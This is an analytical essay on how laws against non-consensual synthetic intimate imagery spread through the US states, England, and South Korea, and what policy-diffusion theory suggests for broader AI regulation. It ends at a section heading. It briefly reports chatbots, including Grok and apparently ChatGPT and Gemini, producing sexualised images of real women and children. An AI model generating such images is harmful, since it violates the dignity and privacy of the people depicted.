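# How Laws on Synthetic Intimate Imagery Spread, and What That Predicts for Broader AI Rules

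## The harm, the kinds of law, and what diffusion means

Synthetic intimate imagery is realistic nude or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable real person, made or altered with software without that person's consent. The press usually calls it "deepfake pornography". Many activists reject the phrase because "pornography" suggests that the person depicted agreed to take part, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Since 2019 nearly every US state, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and the European Union have adopted laws against it. The laws came close together and many are similar, which may be because governments borrowed from one another or because each reacted to the same technology and scandals. Knowing which explanation is right would help predict whether broader AI rules will spread the same way.

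The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a civil society group, looked through eleven deepfake sites and found images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Ding and colleagues cite research on psychological, financial and reputational harm, and on women who withdraw from online life because they fear it. Separate laws cover sexual images of children, so the new statutes mainly protect adults.

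The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) uses the term "digital forgery" for an intimate picture of an identifiable individual that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The English equivalent, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, is the "purported intimate image", which need only appear to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. Neither definition covers audio or requires that the picture fooled anybody. Williams observes in *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* (2023) that makers tend to label and advertise these videos as deepfakes. It is less clear whether such a label could take an image outside the US definition, since a viewer who reads it can tell the picture from a real one.

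### From face-swap forums to chatbots

The technology started with hobbyists on r/deepfakes, a Reddit forum, who in late 2017 used face-swapping models to put famous actresses' faces onto performers' bodies in pornographic films. The models needed many still photographs of one face, so the first victims were celebrities, whose pictures anyone could collect. Using the models also took technical skill, and the results were uneven. Reddit banned the forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018. Many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that combined a video library with a help forum. It had over 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025, after an unnamed service provider cut it off.

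Forum members were soon trading tips for making deepfakes from fewer photographs, which made it possible to target friends, former classmates and colleagues. In 2019 the research firm Deeptrace estimated that there were roughly 15,000 deepfake videos online, double the number a year before, and that 96 percent were pornographic. All the pornographic videos it examined showed women. But American politicians were worrying at the time about faked videos of candidates before the 2020 election.

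DeepNude, an app that appeared around then, needed no film or face swap. It turned a photograph of a person into a fake nude image of them. It could not do this to men because its training images showed only women.

Synthetic intimate images became realistic in the 2020s with larger image models such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Developer platforms have hosted almost 35,000 retrained "deepfake" variants of such models, most of them sexual. Nudification tools are commercial apps and websites that turn a single ordinary photograph, such as a yearbook picture or social media post, into a nude or sexual one within minutes. The analysis firm Graphika followed 34 of these services and counted more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. People later used general-purpose chatbots to make sexualised images too. Reporters at *WIRED* found users of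 ChatGPT and Gemini stripping women in photographs down to bikinis, and at the end of 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images on the social network X.

All this software was immediately available internationally, so a user in Seoul and a user in Minneapolis could open the same website on the same day. Legislators in many countries therefore heard the same complaint at about the same time, whether or not they knew about each other's laws.

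### Seven things a law can target

A legislature can step in at several points between the wish for an image and its arrival in front of an audience. Existing laws aim at seven kinds of conduct:

- Sharing an image (a sharing offence). Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003 in its current form, a person in England who intentionally shares an image that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state, without consent, commits a crime.
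- Threatening to share one. The same Act punishes the threat with up to two years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the image exists.
- Creating one (a creation offence). Since 6 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act has made it a crime in England to create such an image of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone.
- Requesting one. That Act also covers a person who asks somebody else for the image, whether or not anyone makes it and wherever in the world the other party is.
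- Possessing one. In September 2024 South Korea's National Assembly voted for up to three years in prison for buying, saving or watching such material, according to CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos*.
- Failing to remove one (breach of a takedown duty). The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to take down a reported image. They had a year from May 2025 to prepare, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).
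- Supplying the tool (breach of a supplier rule). Since 29 June 2026 the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 has threatened up to three years in prison for anyone who makes or supplies a "generator of purported intimate images", with a defence for those who took "all reasonable steps" against non-consensual use.

A government can pick several of these, and it can leave enforcement to prosecutors, regulators or the victim. California's 2019 law, for instance, let victims sue the person who shared a deepfake, but it did not make sharing one a crime.

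Most of these kinds of law apply to individuals, but takedown duties apply to platforms and supplier rules apply to whoever provides the technology. Both are still fairly rare in the American states. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly targeted technology actors. Laws with the same target can also differ a good deal in what they cover. Tennessee's supplier rule depends on what a tool's makers designed it to do, while Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a provider if somebody used the technology to make a deepfake and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. A nudification app that nobody has yet used could therefore be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. Anyone counting how many states adopted the same policy has to decide whether to treat these two rules as one policy.

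People disagree most about whether the law should ban creating these images. Williams argues that a law limited to sharing leaves a victim with no recourse if she discovers that a colleague or neighbour has made such videos for his own entertainment but hasn't posted them. Rebecca Tushnet, who teaches First Amendment law at Harvard, described the opposing view in the Harvard Gazette interview *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws*. Its proponents hold that the government has no business with what a person makes and keeps in private. They also hold that a broad ban endangers political speech, since sexual mockery of the powerful has a long history (pornographic pamphlets about Marie Antoinette circulated before the French Revolution). The objection is much weaker against sharing offences.

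Tushnet also describes a range of liability rules for toolmakers. At one end, only the user is liable for what the tool produces, which is broadly how American law treats guns. At the other, the toolmaker is in effect an insurer, liable for any misuse however hard it tried to prevent it. The British defence of "all reasonable steps" falls between the two.

### Why older laws missed fabricated images

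Most of these governments already punished people for sharing real intimate photographs, often of an ex-partner. In 2025, South Carolina became the last of the 50 American states to do so. But legislatures wrote the older laws for photographs taken in private and then leaked, and the wording often didn't cover fabricated images.

In English law, the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 created an offence of disclosing private sexual photographs with intent to cause distress, but excluded any picture that was "only private or sexual by virtue of the alteration or combination" of images. If someone ran a woman's holiday snapshot through a nudification tool, sharing the result was not this offence, because the original was neither private nor sexual and all of the nudity came from the alteration. In a face swap, the underlying film was sexual, but the victim appeared in it only because somebody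 had combined two images, so the offence did not cover that either. It did still cover a genuine intimate photograph that someone had merely retouched.

The drafters considered fabricated images and chose to leave them out of the 2015 Act, at a time when no app could produce a convincing one in minutes. The government's explanatory notes to the Act give, as an example of what the offence does not cover, a non-sexual photograph of a person merged with a sexual photograph of somebody else. Two years later, Reddit users began to automate roughly this process.

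Requirements about motive left another gap. The 2015 offence required an intent to cause distress, and many other statutes had similar requirements. But Williams points out that people mostly make and share deepfakes for sexual gratification, often without the victim's knowledge, and a defendant can plausibly say that he acted out of admiration. Virginia left this gap in 2019 when it added "falsely created" images to its revenge-porn law. The change covered deepfakes, but the law still required that the sharer meant to "coerce, harass, or intimidate", so it didn't apply to many of the people who share them.

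The harm is also hard to fit into existing legal concepts, and no amendment fully solves this. Privacy laws mostly protect true secrets, and a fabricated nude reveals none. Deception laws protect people against falsehoods that others believe, but viewers often know the picture is fake. Tushnet told the Harvard Gazette that manipulated images that deceive nobody are very hard to fit into the American legal tradition. She thinks victims of nude images have a slightly stronger legal position than other victims, because they may be able to sue the person who spread the image for invasion of privacy or for "false light", the civil wrong of portraying someone misleadingly.

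The wording needed to fix such a law can be very short. The Online Safety Act 2023 repealed the 2015 offence, according to the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Its replacement took effect on 31 January 2024, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *Intimate image abuse laws in the UK*. The new offence covers an image that "appears to show" a person in an intimate state, and its basic form requires no intent to cause distress. Anyone fixing a law of this kind would probably choose similar words, so similar wording in two countries is rather weak evidence that lawmakers in one read the other's bill.

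### Policy diffusion and its mechanisms

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. In *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define international diffusion as policy decisions "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Their null hypothesis is that each government decides independently.

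That default is harder to overturn than it looks, because a common shock, meaning an event or technology that prompts many governments to act at once, can produce a cluster of similar laws without any borrowing. Gilardi (2016) likewise distinguishes diffusion from convergence, the degree to which policies grow more alike. A shock and diffusion can also occur together. In Simmons and colleagues' example, a change in world prices forces every government to respond, but each response may still depend on what other governments have done.

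Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms, and so do Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*:

- Learning: a government adopts a policy because of evidence about how it worked elsewhere.
- Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation: a government adopts a policy because governments that it respects or resembles have it, whatever the results.
- Competition: a government adopts or avoids a policy because of its effect on the government's economic position against rivals.
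- Coercion: a more powerful government or institution uses force, money, law or control of information to bring about a policy that the weaker one would not otherwise have chosen.

Unlike the other mechanisms, coercion runs down a hierarchy. Within a federation or the EU, it is one form of vertical pressure, which covers influence between levels of government in either direction, through binding law, incentives or example. Shipan and Volden mention that the US federal government got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway funds.

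Learning and emulation are easy to confuse because both begin with looking at another government's law. Shipan and Volden distinguish them by whether the government focuses on the action, which is learning, or on the actor, which is emulation. For example, a child who avoids a hot burner after watching someone touch it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did has imitated. Timing helps to tell the two apart, since a legislature can't learn from a law's results before there are any. A legislature that copies a three-month-old statute may have learned that such a bill can pass, but it is unlikely to have learned that the law reduces abuse.

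The mechanisms are hard to separate in real data because nearly all of them can make a government more likely to act once its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found signs of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitating a larger neighbour faded sooner than the others, and big cities learned more and imitated less than small ones. However, they measured learning indirectly, using how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a rule as a measure of the opportunity to learn. They defended this measure by arguing that antismoking rules had proved effective and that cities seldom repealed them. Most laws on synthetic intimate imagery are too new to have such a record, so the same measure would be weaker evidence of learning for them.

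Whether the spread of these laws is a good guide to the spread of broad AI rules depends largely on why legislatures passed the imagery laws. Broad rules are laws that cover many uses of AI, such as the EU AI Act, or that bind the developers of general-purpose models, such as safety laws for the most capable "frontier" systems. If legislatures acted because one technology and its scandals reached them all at once, broad rules may spread quickly only after a comparable shock. If they copied governments they admire, others could copy the EU AI Act before anyone knows how well it works. If they waited for evidence, broad rules should spread slowly, because their results will take longer to show. Competition for investment could also hold back broad rules even if it did not slow the imagery laws. A state loses no investment by prosecuting a man who made a fake nude image of a colleague, but it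 might by putting duties on the companies that build the models.

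## Adoption: how the laws spread through the US states

The American states are useful for testing these explanations because fifty legislatures faced the same technology at the same time, with little federal law on the subject until Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025. Depending on what one counts, 36, 44 or 48 states had a law by mid-2026.

### What counts as adoption

A state adopts a policy when it first enacts a law of the relevant kind. The main difficulty is deciding which laws count. In July 2026 Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of American politics, counted 48 states with laws on sexual deepfakes, up from 45 a year earlier (Ryan 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). The 48 include states whose only such law concerns child sexual abuse material. Thirty-six states had passed laws covering both children and adults.

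Ding and colleagues used a different method to count their 63 laws in 44 states. In May 2026 they took a list maintained by the advocacy group Public Citizen and selected only the enacted laws that cover people of any age. An October 2025 version of that list, Public Citizen's *Tracker*, already contains 63 such laws in 44 states. The six states without one were Alaska, Mississippi, Missouri, New Mexico, Ohio and West Virginia. Mississippi and West Virginia had laws protecting only minors, and adding them to the 44 gives 46. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* gives the same total for January 2026, so the two organisations seem to agree on the facts and differ over whether to count a law that protects only minors.

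The figure of 36 is harder to reconcile with 44. Ballotpedia tags each bill by topic, and it may give a law that protects people of any age the general tag for sexual material but not the one for child abuse material. A state with only that law would be among the 48 and the 44 but not the 36. This is a guess about how the tagging works, and the category looks unreliable anyway. In January 2026 Ballotpedia put the number of states covering both groups at 18, although its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) had already counted 33. For images of adults, 44 is the better number.

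Child-only laws should be kept separate because counting them as new policies could make the spread look faster than it was. Ballotpedia notes that states have had laws on computer-generated sexual images of children since the 1990s, and it leaves out any introduced before 2019. A child-only law from 2024 may therefore be an update to a decades-old ban.

Sources also disagree about particular states. When Michigan's governor signed a law in August 2025, 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* called Michigan the 48th state to act. It was probably the 46th. 404 Media wrote that laws were "either pending or enacted" everywhere except New Mexico and Missouri, so its count seems to include Alaska and Ohio, which had only pending bills on Public Citizen's list. 404 Media also described Wisconsin's law as protecting only minors, while Public Citizen lists a Wisconsin law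 that covers everyone.

Counts of laws are a less reliable measure of adoption than counts of states. *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026) reports 89 enacted state laws on deepfakes of all kinds up to 19 May 2025. *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for lobbyists and compliance teams, gives 116 for the same month. Part of the gap probably comes from scope, since Fichtner and Strader focused on how states use criminal law, and some deepfake laws only let victims sue. Counting laws also gives extra weight to states that legislate repeatedly, such as California, which accounts for four of the 63 laws that cover everyone.

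A state can also protect people without adopting a new law. In late 2023, some people argued that many states' existing laws on intimate images were already broad enough to cover deepfakes, but legislators wanted to make sure, as MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* reported. The clearest event to count is therefore a state's first statute that expressly covers fabricated sexual images of adults, though victims in states that passed one late may already have had a remedy.

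### From Virginia to the last two states

Virginia acted first, in 2019, and California followed that year. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) lists the next states in order. *Explicit Images*, a list of statutes from the law school at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU Law), adds Wyoming, whose amendment took effect in July 2021. The table combines this information with Public Citizen's total.

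| Period | States adopting their first law on images of adults | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California, Virginia | 2 |
| 2021 | Georgia, Hawaii, Wyoming | 5 |
| 2023 | Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Texas | 9 |
| January 2024 to October 2025 | 35 states | 44 |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | None | 44 |

The early totals are minimums because Public Citizen gives no dates, and a few laws on its list, such as one of Florida's and one of South Dakota's, may belong in the earlier rows. Louisiana is a borderline case because MultiState describes its 2023 law as protecting minors, while Public Citizen lists the same law as covering everyone. Moving all three states would not change the general pattern, in which very few states adopted laws over five years and then most did in less than two.

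The sources do not date enough of the laws to split the 35 reliably between 2024 and 2025, but counts that include child-only laws give a rough idea of the timing. In 2024, 22 states passed 29 laws on explicit deepfakes, by MultiState's count, though some of those states already had one. Between January and July 2025, the number of states with any law on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45, according to Ballotpedia. Legislative calendars explain some of the 2025 increase. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally meet only in odd-numbered years, so any of the three that had not acted in 2023 had to wait until 2025.

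Michigan brought the number of states with a law on synthetic intimate imagery to 46. Two more states passed laws between March and July 2026, leaving only Ohio and New Mexico without one, so the two must be Alaska and Missouri. Alaska's pending bill in October 2025 covered only minors, so the number of states protecting adults may have risen by fewer than two.

Both states still appear to be holdouts in December 2026. Ohio is unusual because its legislators have tried so often. Public Citizen lists three failed Ohio bills covering everyone and two more that were pending in October 2025. One of the pending bills, SB 163, passed the state Senate on 20 May 2026 and went to a House committee a week later, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Senate Bill 163*. *S.B. 163 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson and Keller, 2026) explains that the bill would let adults sue over nude or sexual replicas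 of themselves, extend the state's child-abuse-material offences to AI images, and require AI systems to put a visible watermark on every image and video they generate. In November, Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that legislators were still trying to meet their December deadline but would probably miss it. The watermark rule, which affects AI companies, may have held back a provision that hardly anybody opposes, but Ohio's earlier bills failed too.

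Public Citizen lists two failed bills in New Mexico, one of them a broad measure against all non-consensual deepfakes. The state did, however, sue Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX under its consumer protection law on 1 December 2026, alleging that Grok generated sexualised images of children (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). A count of adopted laws does not include this kind of state action.

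### Schools, Taylor Swift and model bills

Something changed around the end of 2023, and a surge in state laws began in 2024. MultiState's totals for deepfake laws of every kind went from 14 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The most obvious possible cause is the set of fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread on X in late January 2024. They received enormous publicity, and by 31 January the Associated Press had published an explainer on how lawmakers were responding.

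But the growth started before the Swift images. At least four states adopted laws covering adults in 2023, and that December MultiState already expected the trend to continue, with bills lined up in Ohio, California and New Hampshire. It cited recent cases in which someone had made fake nudes of female high-school students and passed them around the school. Parents, school officials and lawmakers had called for new laws. It also cited a count of 113,000 deepfakes uploaded to 35 sexual deepfake sites in the first nine months of 2023, 54 percent more than in all of 2022. By March 2024 children had become a main concern, and the summary of Governing's *AI Being Used to Create Porn Featuring Images of Minors* (2024) notes that celebrities are not the only victims.

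The dates of the first laws of 2024 also fit badly with the idea that Swift's case set off the spread of these laws. Indiana's took effect on 12 March and Kentucky's on 28 March, according to WashU Law. Two months is very little time for a legislature to draft a bill, hear it in both chambers and get it signed, so these bills were probably already under way. The images could still have won votes for them, or persuaded legislators elsewhere to file their own. School cases, which were local and kept happening, seem a better explanation than a single celebrity scandal for the thirteen states that joined in the first half of 2025, a year or more after the Swift images. Nobody has measured the relative effect of the two, which would require at least each bill's filing date.

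There is little sign that legislators worked from a dominant model bill, a ready-made text that an interest group or professional association offers to many legislatures at once. Model bills can spread a policy very quickly even if the adopting states pay no attention to each other. RAINN, the American anti-sexual-violence organisation, urges states to modernise their laws and makes recommendations to legislators, but these leave a lot of drafting to each state. If most states had copied one text, their definitions would match, but Fichtner and Strader found "significant variation in statutory definitions and scope". Tech Policy Press' *US States Struggle to Define Deepfakes and Related Terms* adds that several of the new laws mention artificial intelligence but very few define it.

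Many legislators could start from their own state's revenge-porn law. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that some states amended old laws and others wrote new ones. In WashU Law's list, amendments are more common than new laws, though Louisiana is among the states that wrote a new one. Where a legislature just added a phrase to its existing law, the result will resemble that law more than anything neighbouring states passed.

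### Compared with the laws on real images

Revenge-porn laws took longer to spread than laws on synthetic images. States began passing them in the early 2010s, as websites devoted to such images appeared, and 48 had one by 2023, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States* records that all 50 states and Washington, D.C. had passed one by June 2025. Reaching 48 states therefore took most of a decade, and the last two took about two more years. The laws on synthetic images reached 44 states in just over six years, and 35 of those states adopted theirs in the final 22 months.

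The comparison favors the newer laws, though, because they could build on the older ones. By the time image generators became good, almost every state had made it a crime to share someone's intimate pictures without consent, worked out the penalties and exceptions, and in many cases defended the law in court. Extending such a law to fabricated images could take a few words. The two series overlap in South Carolina, where H 3058, the 2025 law that completed the revenge-porn series, is also the state's entry on Public Citizen's list of laws covering synthetic images of everyone. The second wave was therefore fast partly because states had existing statutes to extend, which most broad AI rules lack.

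### The S-shaped curve

Political scientists have compared how fast policies spread among the states since 1969, when Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* traced 88 programmes across the country and scored each state by how early it tended to adopt. Larger and richer states usually went first, and others looked to leaders in their own region. Adoption also sped up, from roughly half a century for late nineteenth-century programmes to roughly a quarter of a century for those that began after 1930, so six years is very fast even by the later standard.

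Virginia Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, looked at the shape of the spread. If one plots the running total of adopters of a law against time, the result is often an S: a few pioneers, then a steep middle, then a flat top as the last states trickle in. Gray explained this with a simple model of contact, similar to models of how a disease or a rumour spreads. Officials in states with the law meet officials in states without it, and some of these meetings lead to adoption. In each period:

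new adopters = k × (states that have adopted) × (states that have not)

Here k measures how often contact leads to adoption. The number of states that have adopted the policy, multiplied by the number that haven't, is largest when half have adopted, at 25 × 25 = 625. The product is small when almost no states have adopted the policy or almost all have.

Adoption of the imagery laws follows an S-curve, but the middle is too steep for contact between states alone to explain. At the end of 2021, five states had adopted and 45 had not, so the product was 225. Four more states adopted over the next two years, then 35 over the following 22 months, nearly nine times as many in slightly less time. A constant k can't produce that increase, because the product can never exceed 625, which is less than three times 225. Moving Florida, South Dakota and Louisiana into the earlier period would change the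 counts to seven and 32, still more than a fourfold increase. Either contact between states suddenly gained much more influence around the start of 2024, or something outside the states prompted many of them to act at once. The second seems likelier given the school cases and the spread of nudification tools.

The S shape alone is also weak evidence of what drove adoption. If a problem grows steadily worse everywhere, adoption will follow the same curve when most legislatures have a moderate tolerance for the problem, a few act sooner and a few act later.

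### Event history analysis

Researchers usually use event history analysis to separate a state's own reasons for adopting a law from the influence of other states. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry (1990) introduced the method to the study of state policy in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*. They examined whether each state without a lottery adopted one in a given year, rather than how early each state adopted. They found that weak state finances, a coming election and more neighbours with lotteries all made adoption more likely. Neighbours matter partly because people will drive across a border to buy a ticket, which costs their own state revenue. Legislatures have no comparable reason to follow their neighbours on fabricated images.

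The method estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a government that has not yet adopted a policy will do so in a given period. Ballotpedia counted 45 states with a law on sexual deepfakes in July 2025, which left five without one. A year later the count was 48. Three of the five had adopted a law, so the hazard for that year was 3/5 = 0.6.

The hazard, or the share of remaining states that adopted a law in a given period, fell by about half after the first half of 2025. Thirteen of the 18 remaining states adopted in that half-year, a hazard of about 0.72. Three of the last five adopted over the following twelve months, a hazard of 0.6, which is equivalent to about 0.37 per half-year. The number of adoptions per half-year fell by nearly nine-tenths, partly because fewer states were left to adopt. The 12-month hazard is quite fragile because, with only five states left, one more or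 one fewer adoption would change it by 0.2.

A common form of the model, for state i in year t, is:

logit(h_it) = a_t + bX_it + c(share of peers that have adopted by t−1)

- h_it is the hazard. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, h/(1−h), which keeps the predicted hazard between 0 and 1. A hazard of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 and a logit of about 0.41.
- a_t is a separate baseline for each year, common to all states. A common shock, like a new app or a national scandal, shows up here.
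- X_it stands for the state's own characteristics that year, such as whether its legislature met or which party controlled it, and b for their effects.
- The last term is the share of the state's peers, for example its neighbours, that had adopted by the end of the previous year. The coefficient c measures how strongly adoption by peers goes with adoption by the state itself.

If c were 1, a state whose neighbours had all adopted a law would have about 2.7 times the odds of adopting one as an otherwise identical state with no neighbours that had. In 2023, four of the 45 remaining states adopted a law covering adults, so the average hazard was 0.09. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 would raise it to about 0.21. The value of 1 is only an illustration, because no study appears to have estimated c for either the laws on synthetic images or the revenge-porn laws.

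The published research on the state laws is descriptive. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 bills proposed between 2019 and 2024, sorting them by theme and charting them over time. They found a surge in 2024 and fragmented approaches. Fichtner and Strader did a similar analysis of enacted laws and found bipartisan sponsorship. Neither study tests whether one state's law changed the chance that another would follow.

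Fitting the model to these laws would be difficult. If a state's peers are all the other states, the share that has adopted in any year is the same for every state yet to adopt, so its effect cannot be separated from a_t. The peers have to differ from state to state, as neighbours do. Even then, 35 of the 44 adoptions fall within two legislative years, which leaves few years in which some states had many adopting neighbours and others had few. Party control is unlikely to help much to distinguish states. Of the 174 deepfake laws of all kinds that Ballotpedia counted up to July 2025, states under full Republican control enacted 80, states under full Democratic control 69, and states with divided government 25.

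The one-year lag is also a problem because many legislatures sit during the same few months. A bill that passed in Montana in May 2025 could have borrowed from one still in committee in another state, and the model would miss it. A positive c could also arise without any borrowing, if neighbouring states share a television market and hear about the same school scandal. Filing dates and comparisons of the bills' wording would reveal more about borrowing than a longer list of adoption years.

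## Borrowing or a shared trigger: South Korea and the Grok incident

It is hard to tell from adoption dates alone whether one jurisdiction borrowed a law from another. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies and counted each society as separate evidence. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of them might have taken a custom from the same source and would then count as a single observation.

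Laws raise the same question. If 44 American states independently decided to ban synthetic intimate imagery, they are 44 pieces of evidence about how legislatures react to it, but if 40 of them followed the first four, the dates of the bans mostly show how much states copy one another.

Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, use the term "spurious diffusion" for a pattern that looks like diffusion although each government decided independently. They also offer a simple model of the decision. A government compares its current policy, i, with an alternative, j, and switches when:

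nU_j − mU_i > C/p

- m and n are the effectiveness of the current policy and the alternative, from 0 to 1.
- U_i and U_j are their payoffs to the government, in votes and in closeness to the policy it wants.
- C is the cost of changing, which includes the cost of finding an alternative.
- p is the chance that an attempt at reform succeeds.

Suppose a government has a law against sharing real intimate photographs and is considering one that also covers fakes. It values both laws at 10. If n is 0.7, C is 1 and p is 0.5, the right-hand side is 2. While fakes are rare, the old law deals with most cases and m is 0.8. The left-hand side is then 7 − 8 = −1, and the government does nothing. When nudification tools arrive, m drops to 0.3 and the left-hand side rises to 7 − 3 = 4. This is greater than 2, so the government changes its law without looking at any other country's.

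The same inequality applies to diffusion, but other governments' choices change the numbers in it. For example, n rises when a government learns that a policy has worked abroad.

Braun and Gilardi point out that spurious diffusion, in which many governments arrive at similar laws independently, depends on the problem having a fairly obvious solution. Adding fabricated images to an existing offence is one such solution. Imprisoning people for viewing those images is much less obvious, so it is better evidence of borrowing when two countries both do it.

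### Fifty states that never communicate

In a hypothetical case, fifty states have no contact with one another. For four years, each has a 2 percent chance per year of adopting a law. Then a cheap app appears in all of them, and the chance rises to 50 percent per year for four more years.

After the four quiet years, the share of states still without a law is 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, so about 46 states have no law and 4 do. Half of the remaining states then adopt each year, which brings the expected total to 27, 38, 44 and 47 over the next four years. This curve looks a lot like the real American one, which rose from 9 states at the end of 2023 to 44 by October 2025. Since no state in the example is influenced by another's law, a steep curve does not prove diffusion.

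The hazard is more informative than the total. In Gray's contact model, it is proportional to the number of states that have already adopted, so it should be eleven times as high with 44 adopters as with 4. In the imaginary example, it rises once and then stays constant. The actual American figures are 0.72 for the first half of 2025 and 0.6 for the following year. Each covers roughly one session, because most legislatures sit mainly in the first half of the year, so the hazard looks more flat than rising. But the last few states to adopt anything are usually the most reluctant, which could hide the effect of contact.

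### What would show borrowing

Shared wording is the most direct evidence of borrowing, provided it is unusual. An odd exception or a drafting mistake that appears in two statutes is hard to explain except by copying.

Legislators and officials also receive written surveys of foreign law. While Northern Ireland's justice department was preparing offences of creating, requesting and sharing sexual deepfakes, the Assembly's research service gave members a survey covering England, Scotland, South Korea, Australia, the United States, Canada and several EU countries (Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). In Japan, a communications ministry panel received a similar survey in June 2026, Mitsubishi Research Institute's *インターネット上の違法・有害情報対策に関する諸外国動向* (2026), with sections on the EU, Germany, Britain, South Korea and the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. Such surveys prove that officials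 knew of foreign laws, but not that this knowledge changed what they did. Bailie also found that new offences tend to fit the criminal law that each country already has.

The order of adoption can also help distinguish borrowing from a shared trigger. Borrowed laws should spread between governments with ties such as a shared language, a common legal tradition or regular meetings between officials, while laws passed in reaction to scandals should follow the scandals. The two patterns often coincide because people in neighbouring countries read the same news. The strongest evidence of borrowing would be a government that adopted a law soon after dealing with an earlier adopter and had no scandal of its own.

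### South Korea's two scandals

South Korea is nearly the opposite case, because its scandals were large and domestic. Its National Assembly has twice made major changes to the law on fabricated sexual images, both times during an outcry over abuse on the messaging service Telegram.

The first was the Nth Room case. Operators of Telegram chat rooms blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos of themselves and sold access to the videos. In March 2020 police arrested Cho Ju-bin, who ran one of the most notorious rooms, and a court later sentenced him to more than 40 years in prison. The same month the Assembly made it an offence to produce or distribute fabricated sexual images, in Article 14-2 of the country's special act on sexual crimes. By December the courts' sentencing guidelines covered the offence (Supreme Court of Korea's *디지털 성범죄 양형기준* (2020)). The Nth Room videos were mostly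 real footage, but the scandal helped to produce a law on fabricated images.

The new offence left a large gap because it applied only to images created "for the purpose of dissemination", according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). A student who made fake nudes of a classmate and kept them to himself had committed no crime. Enforcement was also weak. The arrest rate for fake sexual material was 48 percent in 2023, far below the rate for other digital sex crimes, and the broadcaster MBC found that about half the defendants who went to trial got suspended sentences.

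The second scandal, about Telegram rooms where members swapped sexual deepfakes of people they knew, built up over several months of 2024. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a women's policy foundation in Gyeonggi Province, traces it from a case at Seoul National University in the first half of the year to one at Inha University in August, and then to groups of pupils in schools. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, written at the state criminology institute, dates the start of the national uproar to 19 August.

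Lawmakers moved fast. On 27 August alone they filed five bills on deepfake sexual material (The Asia Business Daily's *Punishment for Possession of Deepfake Sexual Crime Materials*). By 4 September there were 28 deepfake bills, 18 of them amendments to the special act (The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Rush to Propose Multiple Legislations*). The judiciary committee approved an agreed text on 25 September with the support of both main parties (The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024)), and the full Assembly passed it the next day, 38 days after the uproar began. The broad AI Basic Act passed that December, after its bills had been discussed for years.

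The amended act took effect in October 2024 and made two main changes:

- Creating a fabricated sexual image without consent became a crime whether or not the maker meant to distribute it. Bailie gives the maximum as seven years in prison.
- Possessing, buying, saving or watching one became a crime for the first time. Offenders face a maximum of three years in prison or a 30-million-won fine, then worth about $22,200 (*Cabinet approves bill revision to punish possessing, watching deepfake porn* (2024)).

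In November the Assembly went further and let police work undercover in digital sex-crime cases with adult victims, which they could previously do only when the victims were minors. Of the 273 members present, 272 voted for the change, according to *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024).

### Did Korean lawmakers borrow?

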